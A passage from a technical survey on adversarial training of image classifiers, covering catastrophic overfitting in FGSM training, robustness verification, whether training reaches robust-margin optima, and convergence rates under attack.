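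Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they expose the network to perturbations from the whole ball instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD perturbations forced into the corners. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety of perturbations made no difference. They attribute the benefit of random starts to shorter perturbations, for which the linear approximation is more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with random starts when they stopped both runs early (45.4% and 45.6%).

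In these experiments, random starts prevented the collapse up to a radius of 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, but at larger radii. Adding a penalty that keeps the gradients in each ball aligned prevented the collapse at every radius tested, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

### Why the training loss does not prevent the collapse

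The most recent explanation concerns the path of the weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the weights' accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under attack throughout.

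Pan then evaluated the network along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the path. For pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77% along the same path. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to return the weights to the robust region.

A robust network and a fragile one can satisfy the margin problem's constraints at the FGSM inputs almost equally well. The experiment shows that training can move from one kind of network to the other without a visible change in the loss it minimizes. It does not test the convergence theorem, because the network contains normalization layers and its adversarial loss was not close to zero.

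After the collapse, accuracy also rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack, which is somewhat stronger than FGSM, although ten steps were enough to break the network. A defender who tested the network with only three steps would conclude that robustness had improved. The first sign of trouble was a decline in the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, which did not show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

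Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under attack on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. Resets combined with a modified training loss prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs, whereas two of four runs without resets collapsed. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, because the average there eventually drifts along with the weights. Pan supports the general account of the drift with informal propositions, not a proof.

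Other explanations concern what the network learns from the attacked images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, which trains a network to react to a hidden pattern. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain patterns that reveal the correct class, and that the network learns to recognize them. After FGSM training with random starts at a radius of 16/255, their network had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Fine-tuning on clean images repaired the network only temporarily, but penalizing unusually large deviations among the weights kept training stable. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead reports that the network forgets features that several classes share.

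These accounts are compatible with Pan's. A network that recognizes the attack's own patterns can have a low loss at the attacked inputs without being robust, which would explain why minimizing the loss does not prevent the change. None of these accounts gives a condition that one could check before training to rule out the collapse.

### What verification would add

Verification can prove that a particular network is robust without assuming that the attack is exact. It computes $m_i(\theta)$, or a lower bound on it, over all inputs in the ball. If the result is positive for every training example, some rescaled copy of the network satisfies the constraints, however the network was trained. Repeating the computation at larger radii can show how far the robustness extends beyond $\varepsilon$, without the large slack of the general Lipschitz bound.

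Testing many points cannot replace such a proof in high dimensions. Suppose the Lipschitz bound guarantees correct predictions within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of each tested point. Comparing volumes shows that covering the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ takes at least $2^d$ points, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has $d=784$ pixels.

A ReLU network's output is linear in the input, up to a constant, as long as no neuron switches on or off, and an exact method can use this. Mixed-integer programming introduces a binary variable for each neuron that can switch inside the ball, then searches for the combination with the lowest output. Thirty such neurons give up to about a billion combinations. Solvers can discard many of them early, but the problem is NP-hard in general.

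Wong and colleagues applied this method to small convolutional networks they had trained on handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classify correctly under attack, or provably classify correctly under every perturbation.

| Training attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
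| FGSM with random starts | 97.5 | 96.8 | 88.8 |

At radius 0.1, the verified figures are within one percentage point of the results under attack, so both networks really are robust at that radius. The verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time at 0.3, the radius used in training, and for networks for datasets more complex than handwritten digits.

Faster methods compute a lower bound on the output instead of its exact minimum. Interval arithmetic, for example, computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, but does not account for inputs that neurons share. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ at the input $(1,1)$, with changes of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, the output equals $x_2$ and is never below 0.5, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 1 and 3 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5,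 which gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the network is robust.

One can also train on such a bound directly. For a fully connected ReLU network without biases beyond the first layer, the interval bound is homogeneous of order $L$ in the parameters and meets the regularity conditions that the clean proof requires. The reduction used for exact attacks therefore applies with the interval bound in place of $m_i$, and gradient flow leads to KKT points of a problem that requires this bound to be at least 1 for every example. These constraints are stricter than those of the robust-margin problem and exclude some robust networks, so training may fail to satisfy them at radii where the robust-margin problem has a solution. But a training loss below 1 is enough to prove that the network classifies every ball correctly.

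## Is the KKT point a network with the largest robust margin?

For fully connected linear networks, every KKT point of the robust-margin problem has the largest possible robust margin. ReLU networks have no such guarantee, and training can end at a KKT point that has networks with larger robust margins arbitrarily close to it. A network with the largest robust margin also may not have the largest robust radius.

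The KKT conditions use only first derivatives, so in general they do not guarantee a minimum. They do guarantee one if the objective is convex and every output margin is a concave function of the parameters. In that case, the straight line from a KKT point to any better feasible point would stay feasible, and the objective would start decreasing immediately along it, which the KKT conditions rule out.

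In a deep network, that line can leave the feasible region, so a KKT point may be a local optimum but not a global one. It may also not be a local optimum, because whether the norm rises or falls along a curved constraint depends on second derivatives, which the KKT conditions don't include.

### Clean training, architecture by architecture

In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro asked which kind of KKT point gradient flow reaches in the standard margin problem for networks without biases. The table lists their results about the limit, with and without extra conditions on it. Unlike fully connected and diagonal networks, convolutional networks share weights, meaning that they apply the same weights at several positions.

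| Network | Condition on the limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | None | Global |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | None | May not be local |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | No neuron has zero weights | Global |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | No neuron has zero weights | May not be local |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | No neuron has input zero at any example | Local, may not be global |
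| Two-layer linear or ReLU, shared weights | No neuron has input zero at any example | May not be local |
| Diagonal linear or ReLU, three or more layers | No neuron has input zero at any example | May not be local |

The positive results for two-layer networks come from a change of variables. A neuron with input weights $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$ affects the output only through the product $u_j=v_jw_j$, as long as it does not switch on or off at any example. At the limit, $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$, so half the squared parameter norm equals $\sum_j\|u_j\|$. This sum is convex in the products and the output margins are linear in them, so the KKT point solves a convex problem. Neurons in a linear network never switch, so the solution is a global optimum. In a ReLU network, small parameter changes do not switch a neuron whose pre-activation is nonzero at every example, so if this holds for all neurons,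 the solution is at least a local optimum.

A neuron with zero weights breaks the argument because it satisfies the KKT conditions automatically, even if giving it nonzero weights would help. A ReLU neuron with input exactly zero causes a similar problem. One such case has four positive examples at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and four neurons of equal size that each start in the direction of a different example. Each neuron keeps its direction, and the limit has squared norm 8. But each neuron has input zero at the two neighbouring examples. Tilting all four slightly clockwise makes each neuron contribute to the output at one neighbouring example, so the norm can be reduced.

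For deeper networks, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro also considered a weaker property, that each layer is optimal when the others stay fixed. Linear networks of any depth have this property globally, even with shared weights, so any improvement must change at least two layers. ReLU networks have it locally if no neuron has input zero, but the example with four neurons shows that it can fail otherwise.

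### A neuron that never switches on

The counterexample for fully connected ReLU networks has two neurons and two positive examples, $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$. Suppose that the first neuron starts on at both examples with a positive output weight, and the second starts off at both. The gradient for the second neuron is zero, so its weights never change. The first neuron must fit both examples alone. The first coordinate of its weight vector stays bounded while the second grows without limit, so it turns toward $(0,1)$. The second neuron becomes negligible relative to the growing norm, and after rescaling the limit is

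$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0.$$

Both outputs equal 1, and the squared norm is 8. The first neuron has to be large because it points at an angle of about 76° to each example.

A better network uses the second neuron for $x_2$. For a small number $s>0$, set

$$w_1=(\tfrac s2,\,2-2s),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(-\sqrt{2s},\,0),\quad v_2=\sqrt{2s}.$$

At $x_1$ the second neuron is off, and the first gives $2\big(\tfrac s2+\tfrac{2-2s}4\big)=1$. At $x_2$ the first neuron gives $1-2s$ and the second adds $2s$, so both constraints hold. The squared norm is $8-4s+\tfrac{17}4s^2$, which is below 8 for small $s>0$. With $s=0.1$ it is about 7.64. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily small, the limit of training is not a local optimum.

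The best network has one neuron aligned with each example and a squared norm of about 3.88, so its normalized margin is about twice as large. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro note that the gap becomes arbitrarily large as the angle between the two examples approaches 180°. The failure also persists when the data change slightly.

Most of their other counterexamples start from specially chosen parameters, and they do not estimate how likely those parameters are. This one occurs with positive probability under standard random initialization, about 0.6% for Gaussian weights.

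Wide networks are less likely to lack a useful neuron. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) studies the limit of infinite width, where the initial neurons can cover every direction. It shows that clean training, if it converges, finds the largest margin relative to the variation norm, which for a two-layer network is the smallest total of $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$ over all ways of writing the function as a sum of neurons. Maximizing this margin is therefore equivalent to solving the standard margin problem globally.

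### Which results carry over to adversarial training?

At $\varepsilon=0$ the robust-margin problem is the standard margin problem, so the counterexamples rule out any theorem that guarantees optimality for all homogeneous networks and all $\varepsilon\ge0$. They do not settle whether the KKT point is optimal at a particular positive radius. At positive radii, Tsilivis and colleagues proved global optimality for plain linear classifiers but not for diagonal networks, and there seems to be no published optimality theorem or counterexample for nonlinear networks.

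Several cases can nevertheless be settled by calculation. The answers below are derivations for exact attacks, not published theorems.

**Fully connected linear networks.** The KKT conditions already imply that the product of the layers is the best linear classifier at every depth. They also imply

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top$$

for neighbouring layers, and that every layer has rank one. All layers then have the same norm and line up with each other, which is the cheapest way to produce a given product. Every KKT point is therefore a global optimum in the parameters too, for every radius at which the problem has a solution.

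In the two-neuron ReLU network, suppose the attacker can move each example by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon<\tfrac14$. Suppose also that the first neuron has a positive output weight and starts out active throughout the $\varepsilon$-balls around both examples, while the second starts out inactive throughout them. The second neuron again never changes, and the first again turns toward $(0,1)$. The worst perturbation of each example then approaches $(0,-\varepsilon)$, which lowers the example's second coordinate to $\tfrac14-\varepsilon$. In the limit, the squared parameter norm is $2/(\tfrac14-\varepsilon)$. With one neuron per example, it would be $4/(\|x_1\|-\varepsilon)$, the smallest possible value.

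| Radius ε | Squared norm, training | Squared norm, optimum | Robust margin, training | Robust margin, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 3.88 | 0.125 | 0.258 |
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 4.08 | 0.100 | 0.245 |
| 0.20 | 40.00 | 4.81 | 0.025 | 0.208 |

The limit is still not a local optimum. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ it has $w_1=(0,2.236)$ and $v_1=2.236$. Changing $w_1$ to $(0.021,\,2.136)$ and setting $w_2=(-0.316,\,0)$ and $v_2=0.316$ satisfies both robust constraints with a squared norm of 9.76. Smaller changes of the same kind also lower the norm, and such changes exist for every $\varepsilon<\tfrac14$. The starts that lead to this limit again have positive probability.

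A stronger attack makes the result worse here, since the ratio of the best robust margin to the one that training reaches grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\tfrac14$. The robust radius is also smaller. If an output of zero counts as an error, the trained network has a robust radius of 0.25 at every $\varepsilon$ in the table, compared with 1.03 for the optimum.

**Deep diagonal networks.** With three or more layers, the KKT point can fail to be optimal at every radius for which the problem has a solution. One example has a single positive data point $(1,1)$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon<1$, and all parameters initialized to 1. For nonnegative classifier weights, the robust output margin is $(1-\varepsilon)(w_1+w_2)$, so the attack only rescales the clean problem. By symmetry, training keeps $w_1=w_2$. With three layers, the squared parameter norm needed for $w$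 is $3(w_1^{2/3}+w_2^{2/3})$, which is smaller for unequal weights than for equal weights with the same sum. Putting all the weight on one coordinate gives a robust margin 1.41 times as large for the same parameter norm. This failure depends on the symmetric start, because a small initial difference between the coordinates would normally grow during training.

**Two-layer ReLU networks with no neuron at its threshold.** The local optimality result also extends to positive radii if no neuron has input zero at any worst perturbation of any example. The clean result requires this at the clean examples instead. Under this condition, a small change in the parameters moves the worst perturbations only slightly or selects among them, and no neuron switches there. Near the KKT point, each $m_i$ is a minimum of functions that are linear in the products $u_j$, so it is concave in the products and the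 clean proof applies.

This condition is harder to satisfy than in clean training. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in the input, so if its lowest value in the ball occurs only at an interior point, some neuron must switch between active and inactive at that point.

**Leaky ReLU networks on symmetric data.** A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora proved that the two-layer leaky ReLU network with the largest normalized margin computes a linear function if the dataset is linearly separable and every example $x$ comes with $-x$ under the opposite label. They paired each neuron with a copy whose weights all have the opposite sign, then rescaled the network to its original norm. The new output is $\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(-x)\big)$, which is linear in $x$ and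 has at least the same margin.

The same step works for exact attacks. After this step, the output margin at a perturbed example is the average of the original margins at that input and at its mirror image, so the smallest robust margin cannot decrease. A linear classifier can therefore always achieve the largest robust margin on such data, though this does not prove that adversarial training reaches that margin.

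Convex optimization is another route to a global optimum, but it is not exact for adversarial training either. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) considers adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network with a penalty on the squared parameters, and replaces it with a convex problem whose minimum is an upper bound on the original minimum. The gap shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

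### Why the best robust margin may not give the best robust radius

How quickly the output falls beyond distance $\varepsilon$ does not affect the robust margin, but it does affect the robust radius. A network with two parameters and a single number as input shows the difference:

$$f(a,b;x)=a^2(4-2x)+b^2\big(2-\tfrac12x\big).$$

The only training example is $x=0$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may move it by up to 1. The worst input is $x=1$, where the output is $2a^2+1.5b^2$. The largest robust margin is therefore 2, which the network attains at $b=0$. Gradient flow reaches this direction from any start with $a\ne0$, because $a$ has a larger relative growth rate than $b$. With $b=0$, the output is zero at $x=2$, so the robust radius is 2.

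With $a=0$ instead, the robust margin is only 1.5, but the output stays positive up to $x=4$. The part of the network that depends on $b$ has a lower output near the example and falls more slowly. Training finds the global optimum of the robust-margin problem, but the resulting network has half the best possible robust radius.

The same conflict affects the nearly orthogonal datasets of Vardi and colleagues. The norm of the global optimum stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ the optimum is one of the KKT points whose predictions their perturbation changes. Finding the global optimum would therefore not remove this vulnerability.

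A larger training radius can change which network is optimal. In the two-parameter example, the lowest output within distance $\varepsilon$ is $a^2(4-2\varepsilon)+b^2(2-\tfrac12\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 4. Above $\varepsilon=\tfrac43$, the coefficient of $b^2$ is larger, so the optimum moves to $a=0$ and the robust radius doubles to 4. More generally, if $\varepsilon$ is just below the largest robust radius that any network can achieve on all training examples, every feasible network has a robust radius close to that maximum, even if the network is not optimal.

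## Does real adversarial training get close to the limit the theorem describes?

The convergence theorem for exact attacks applies once the total adversarial loss falls below 1, or below $\log 2$ for the logistic loss. This condition is strict, since with 50,000 training examples the average exponential loss has to be below 0.00002. Pushing the loss that low can reduce robustness on new inputs, which the next section covers. Existing proofs that training reaches such a low loss cover only special networks and datasets. Even when the loss goes to zero, the parameter direction can converge so slowly that no realistic run comes close to the limit.

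### When does the adversarial loss become small enough?

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proved that adversarial training reaches a small loss if the network is wide enough. The result holds for any attack, even one whose perturbations jump as the parameters change. The weights of a very wide network need to move only a short distance from their random start to fit the data, and over that distance the output is almost linear in the weights. Training then resembles an online learning problem in which an opponent picks a new, nearly convex loss at every step, and online learning theory bounds the loss at the best step of the run.

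For a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and a target loss $\tau$, the required width is of order $R^4/\tau^2$. Here $R$ is chosen so that some network within distance $R$ of the initial weights fits all perturbed examples. Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists in the infinite-width limit, and $R$ can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

Since the required width grows as $\tau$ shrinks, the theorem does not show that the loss of any particular network goes to zero. It does not need to show this if the attack is exact and the network is homogeneous, because gradient flow then takes the loss to zero once it is below the threshold. But for the logistic loss and 50,000 examples, the threshold corresponds to an average loss of only about 0.000014, and setting $\tau$ to this value makes the factor $1/\tau^2$ alone about 5 billion. If the attack is only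 approximate, the theorem bounds the loss only at the perturbations the attack finds.

Robust fitting needs larger networks in the worst case. Gao and colleagues showed this using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a family can robustly fit any labels on any $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions that are more than twice the perturbation radius apart, its VC dimension is at least of order $nd$. A VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough to fit the clean inputs. At fixed depth, a network therefore needs at least order $nd$ parameters for robust fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million. A particular dataset may need far fewer parameters.

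Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, removed the width requirement for easier data, which a linear classifier separates with Euclidean margin $\gamma$. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer leaky ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, and the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $\gamma$.

They also made the attack maximize the reflected loss $-\log(1+e^{z})$ instead of the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the output margin. The logistic loss is nearly flat when $z$ is large, so an attack that follows its raw gradient barely changes the input. At $z=10$, the slope of the logistic loss is about $-0.00005$ and that of the reflected loss is about $-1$. Both losses fall as $z$ rises, so the same perturbation maximizes both. The change makes no difference to PGD with sign or normalized steps, which don't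 depend on the gradient's length.

The main theorem bounds the probability that some allowed perturbation pushes the output to the wrong side of zero by more than $\beta$, after scaling the hidden weights to norm one. If the fixed output weights also have norm one, $\beta$ must be at least $2(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs. This weakens the theorem considerably, because a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the scaled output by at most $\varepsilon$. For $\alpha\le\tfrac12$, $\beta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so a correctly classified input can never count as an error, and a bound on clean errors would already imply the result. For $\alpha=1$, the network is linear, $\beta$ can be zero, and the theorem bounds the true robust error.

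A lemma in the proof is more useful for the question of whether the loss gets small. Let $v$ be the unit vector that separates the data with margin $\gamma$. Every perturbed input satisfies $y\langle v,x+\delta\rangle\ge\gamma-\varepsilon>0$, so each update moves the hidden weights toward the same target, whatever perturbation the attack chose. Mianjy and Arora conclude that the expected value of

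$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(\theta;x+\delta)}}$$

becomes as small as desired, for any width and any attack within the radius. The number of steps grows like $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2$, so raising $\varepsilon$ from 50% to 90% of $\gamma$ makes the bound about 25 times larger.

For a finite training set and an exact attack, the lemma implies that training can meet the theorem's loss condition. The logistic loss of an example is $-\log(1-p)$, so the total is below $\log2$ whenever the values of $p$ add up to less than $\tfrac12$. With enough small steps, some iterate meets this bound with probability as close to 1 as desired. The network is homogeneous in its hidden weights, so gradient flow from that iterate takes the adversarial loss to zero. This argument requires linearly separable data, for which a nonlinear network is unnecessary.

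### Training that never settles

Adversarial training can fail to converge even for linear classifiers if it fully retrains the classifier against each set of perturbations. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied this procedure as a game in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The attacker finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbations for the current classifier, the defender finds the best classifier for those perturbed inputs, and they repeat. The defender minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$ at output margin $z$, plus a penalty on the squared weights.

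A feature is non-robust if its mean in each class is at most $\varepsilon$ from zero. The attacker can then move the mean to zero or past it, so the retrained classifier gives the feature zero weight or a weight of the opposite sign. The next attack reverses the shift.

In one example, the training set is the point $(1,\,0.1)$ with label $+1$ and its mirror image with label $-1$, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If the current weights are both positive, the attacker moves the positive point to $(0.7,\,-0.2)$. With a small penalty, the best classifier for this input has weights of about $(1.32,\,-0.38)$. The attacker then moves the point to $(0.7,\,0.4)$, and the best classifier becomes $(1.08,\,0.62)$. Training alternates between these two classifiers forever. Their worst-case output margins are $0.77$ and $0.63$, so both withstand the attack, but neither reaches zero hinge loss at the worst perturbation.

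Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights also fail to converge on distributions with one informative robust feature and many non-robust ones, if the number of non-robust features and the penalty are large enough. But the game has an equilibrium, in which the classifier gives non-robust features zero weight. The defender can find this classifier by directly minimizing the formula for the worst-case loss. On the two-example dataset, this gives weights of about $(1.43,\,0)$ and a hinge loss of zero at every allowed perturbation.

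Standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations after every gradient step, so with small steps it behaves much more like direct minimization than like this game. Training on the same stored perturbations for many steps would be closer to the game.

### How long a two-neuron network takes

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* measures the speed of clean training in a case where the limit is as robust as possible. The training inputs are the numbers $-1$ and $1$, each labeled with its own sign, and the network is

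$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

The output weights stay fixed, so the network is homogeneous of order 1. Once the average exponential loss is below $\tfrac12$, gradient flow converges in direction to $(w_1,b_1,w_2,b_2)\propto(1,1,-1,1)$. In this limit, the decision boundary is at $x=0$, and both examples have a robust radius of 1, the largest possible.

Gradient descent has the same limit. After some time, each neuron is active on only one of the two examples, and the updates with step size $\eta$ become

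$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},\qquad b_1\leftarrow b_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},$$

$$w_2\leftarrow w_2-\tfrac\eta2e^{-(b_2-w_2)},\qquad b_2\leftarrow b_2+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(b_2-w_2)}.$$

The difference $w_1-b_1$ and the sum $w_2+b_2$ no longer change, so the network keeps a permanent trace of its starting point. The decision boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to half of $(w_1-b_1)+(w_2+b_2)$, which is zero only for exceptional starting points. The denominator grows like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The robust radius therefore approaches 1 at rate $1/\ln t$ and no faster, for almost every starting point that meets the loss condition and every step size up to $0.5$.

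Getting ten times closer to the optimum requires making $\ln t$ ten times larger, which means raising $t$ to the tenth power. A run that gets within some distance of the optimum in $10^5$ steps would need about $10^{50}$ steps to get within a tenth of that distance.

Standard initialization sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary at zero, and training then moves it away. The table shows training from $w_1=2.8$ and $w_2=-0.2$ in the limit of small steps.

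| Step size × number of steps | Boundary $x^*$ | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.214 | 0.786 |
| $10^3$ | 0.154 | 0.846 |
| $10^6$ | 0.085 | 0.915 |
| $10^9$ | 0.058 | 0.942 |

The boundary comes back to within 0.1 of the optimum at a training time of about $10^5$, and to within 0.01 at a time of about $6\times10^{55}$. By comparison, 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 78,000 steps.

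*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* also proves an explicit lower bound for finite times,

$$x^*\ge\frac1{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)}\qquad\text{for } t\ge 7/\eta.$$

It holds for initial weights $w_1$ between 2.7 and 3 and $w_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0, which standard random initialization produces only about 0.15% of the time. It is also conservative, giving 0.015 at a training time of $10^3$, a tenth of the value in the table.

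Simulations tested more typical starts, and 2,368 of 10,000 random initializations reached a small loss. In about 10% of these, the numerator tends to a value of at least 1 in absolute value, so coming within 0.01 of the optimal radius requires $w_1-w_2$ to reach about 100. That takes roughly $e^{100}\approx10^{43}$ steps.

### Does an attack change the speed?

The two-neuron theorem concerns clean training, and the rate changes when the same network is trained against an exact attack with $0<\varepsilon<1$. Suppose $w_1>0>w_2$. The output then never decreases in $x$, so the worst perturbations move the inputs to $-s$ and $s$, where $s=1-\varepsilon$. While the first neuron is active only at $s$, its weight and bias grow in the ratio $s:1$, so $b_1-sw_1$, its input at $-s$, rises until it reaches zero.

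In clean training $s=1$, so this input stays constant. With an attack, it reaches zero in finite time. If it rose above zero, the negative example would activate the neuron and, late in training, push the input back down. Gradient flow therefore keeps $b_1=sw_1$, and for the same reason $b_2=-sw_2$. Under these equations, the starting point has no permanent effect. Both $e^{2sw_1}$ and $e^{2s|w_2|}$ then grow linearly at the same rate, so the difference between $w_1$ and $|w_2|$ shrinks like $1/t$, and $x^*$ shrinks like $1/(t\ln t)$.

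This calculation covers only gradient flow on one dataset and is not a published theorem, but it shows that a rate for clean training does not automatically apply to adversarial training. It does not show that attacks speed up training in general, since linear classifiers are a counterexample.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* gives a matching upper and lower rate for logistic regression under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. If some linear classifier withstands the attack, gradient descent with any constant step size brings the adversarial loss to zero at a rate of about $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. The distance between the normalized weights and the robust maximum-margin direction is at most of order

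$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}.$$

The earlier bound by Li, Fang and colleagues was of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

A dataset of two positive examples, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, shows that the new rate cannot be improved in general. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, the best direction is $(1,0)$. After the first step both weights are positive, so the attack subtracts $\tfrac14$ from each coordinate of both examples, which gives the perturbed inputs $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Only the second can increase $w_2$.

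The first weight grows like $4\ln t$. The gradient for the second is proportional to $e^{-(w_1+w_2)/4}$, and so roughly to $e^{-w_2/4}/t$. Therefore $e^{w_2/4}$ grows like the sum of $1/t$, which grows like $\ln t$, and $w_2$ grows like $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of the second weight to the first goes to zero, but slowly. At $t=10^6$, $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is 0.19, and it does not fall to a tenth of that until about $t=10^{130}$.

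The slow convergence reduces robustness only slightly here. When $w_2/w_1=0.19$, the smaller of the two examples' robust radii is 0.46 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, compared with 0.5 in the limit. Both values are well above the training radius of 0.25.

### A dataset for every time budget

The constants in these rates depend on the dataset, and no bound on the loss holds for all datasets at once. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2 and any number of steps $T>64/\varepsilon$, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* constructs a dataset on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is at least $\ln(1+\varepsilon/192)$, whatever the constant step size. The dataset has one positive example,

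$$x=\big(2,\,\tfrac1q,\dots,\tfrac1q\big),\qquad q=4T^2,$$

with $q^2$ small coordinates. The best classifier uses only the first coordinate.

The small coordinates are all below $\varepsilon$, so the attack can reverse their signs. Each gradient step therefore pushes the weights on these coordinates toward zero, but a constant step overshoots, so the weights keep changing sign. Each weight is small, but there are so many that together they can outweigh the progress on the first coordinate. Smaller steps reduce this effect but also slow progress.

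For $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the example has 16 trillion small coordinates of size $2.5\times10^{-7}$. With a step size above about 0.0001, the loss after 1000 steps is at least 24, so the attack still fools the classifier. With smaller steps, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is above 0.005, which is less than $\log2$. The result therefore does not rule out that training reaches the margin theorem's threshold within 1000 steps.

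If training continues, the loss on this dataset goes to zero, but it also increases at infinitely many steps. Between sign changes, the clean input slowly moves the small weights further from zero, and late in training this can lower the worst-case output by more than the first coordinate raises it. For clean logistic regression, by contrast, Wu and colleagues proved that the loss may rise at first with a large step size, but after some time it never increases again. A step size proportional to $T$ can also reduce the clean loss to order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

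The proof that a deep network's smoothed robust margin never falls relies on the loss never rising. This holds for gradient flow with an exact attack, but with finite steps the loss can rise at every stage of training. A linear classifier's direction still converges despite these increases. A proof for deep networks trained with finite steps would need to allow for temporary increases in the loss.

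### Sharpness in neural networks

Step size also affects training through the sharpness of the loss, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$ along some direction, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by $1-\eta h$, so training diverges if $h>2/\eta$. In clean training of neural networks, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around that value, which is called the edge of stability.

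*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* reports that in adversarial training using FGSM attacks with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2/255 to 4/255, the sharpness instead rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend, to well below $2/\eta$. The experiments trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on 1,000 images from four classes of CIFAR-10, with every gradient step computed on all the images. The same happened with $\ell_2$ attacks, with PGD, and on a dataset of house numbers.

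When random perturbations replaced the attack, the sharpness of a convolutional network behaved as it did in clean training, so using different inputs at every step does not by itself explain the decline.

A possible mechanism appears in a two-parameter model that predicts $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$. Its only training example is $z=0$ with target 0. Near zero error, the clean loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, which is minimal whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero. Training on this loss from the starting points studied ends at $a=0$, where the curvature $b^2$ is close to $2/\eta$. If the attacker can move $z$ by $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss becomes $\tfrac12(|a|+\varepsilon)^2b^2$. This is zero only at $b=0$, where the curvature is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. Adversarial training also brings $a$ down to order $\sqrt\eta$, so the final curvature is of order $\eta+\varepsilon^2$.

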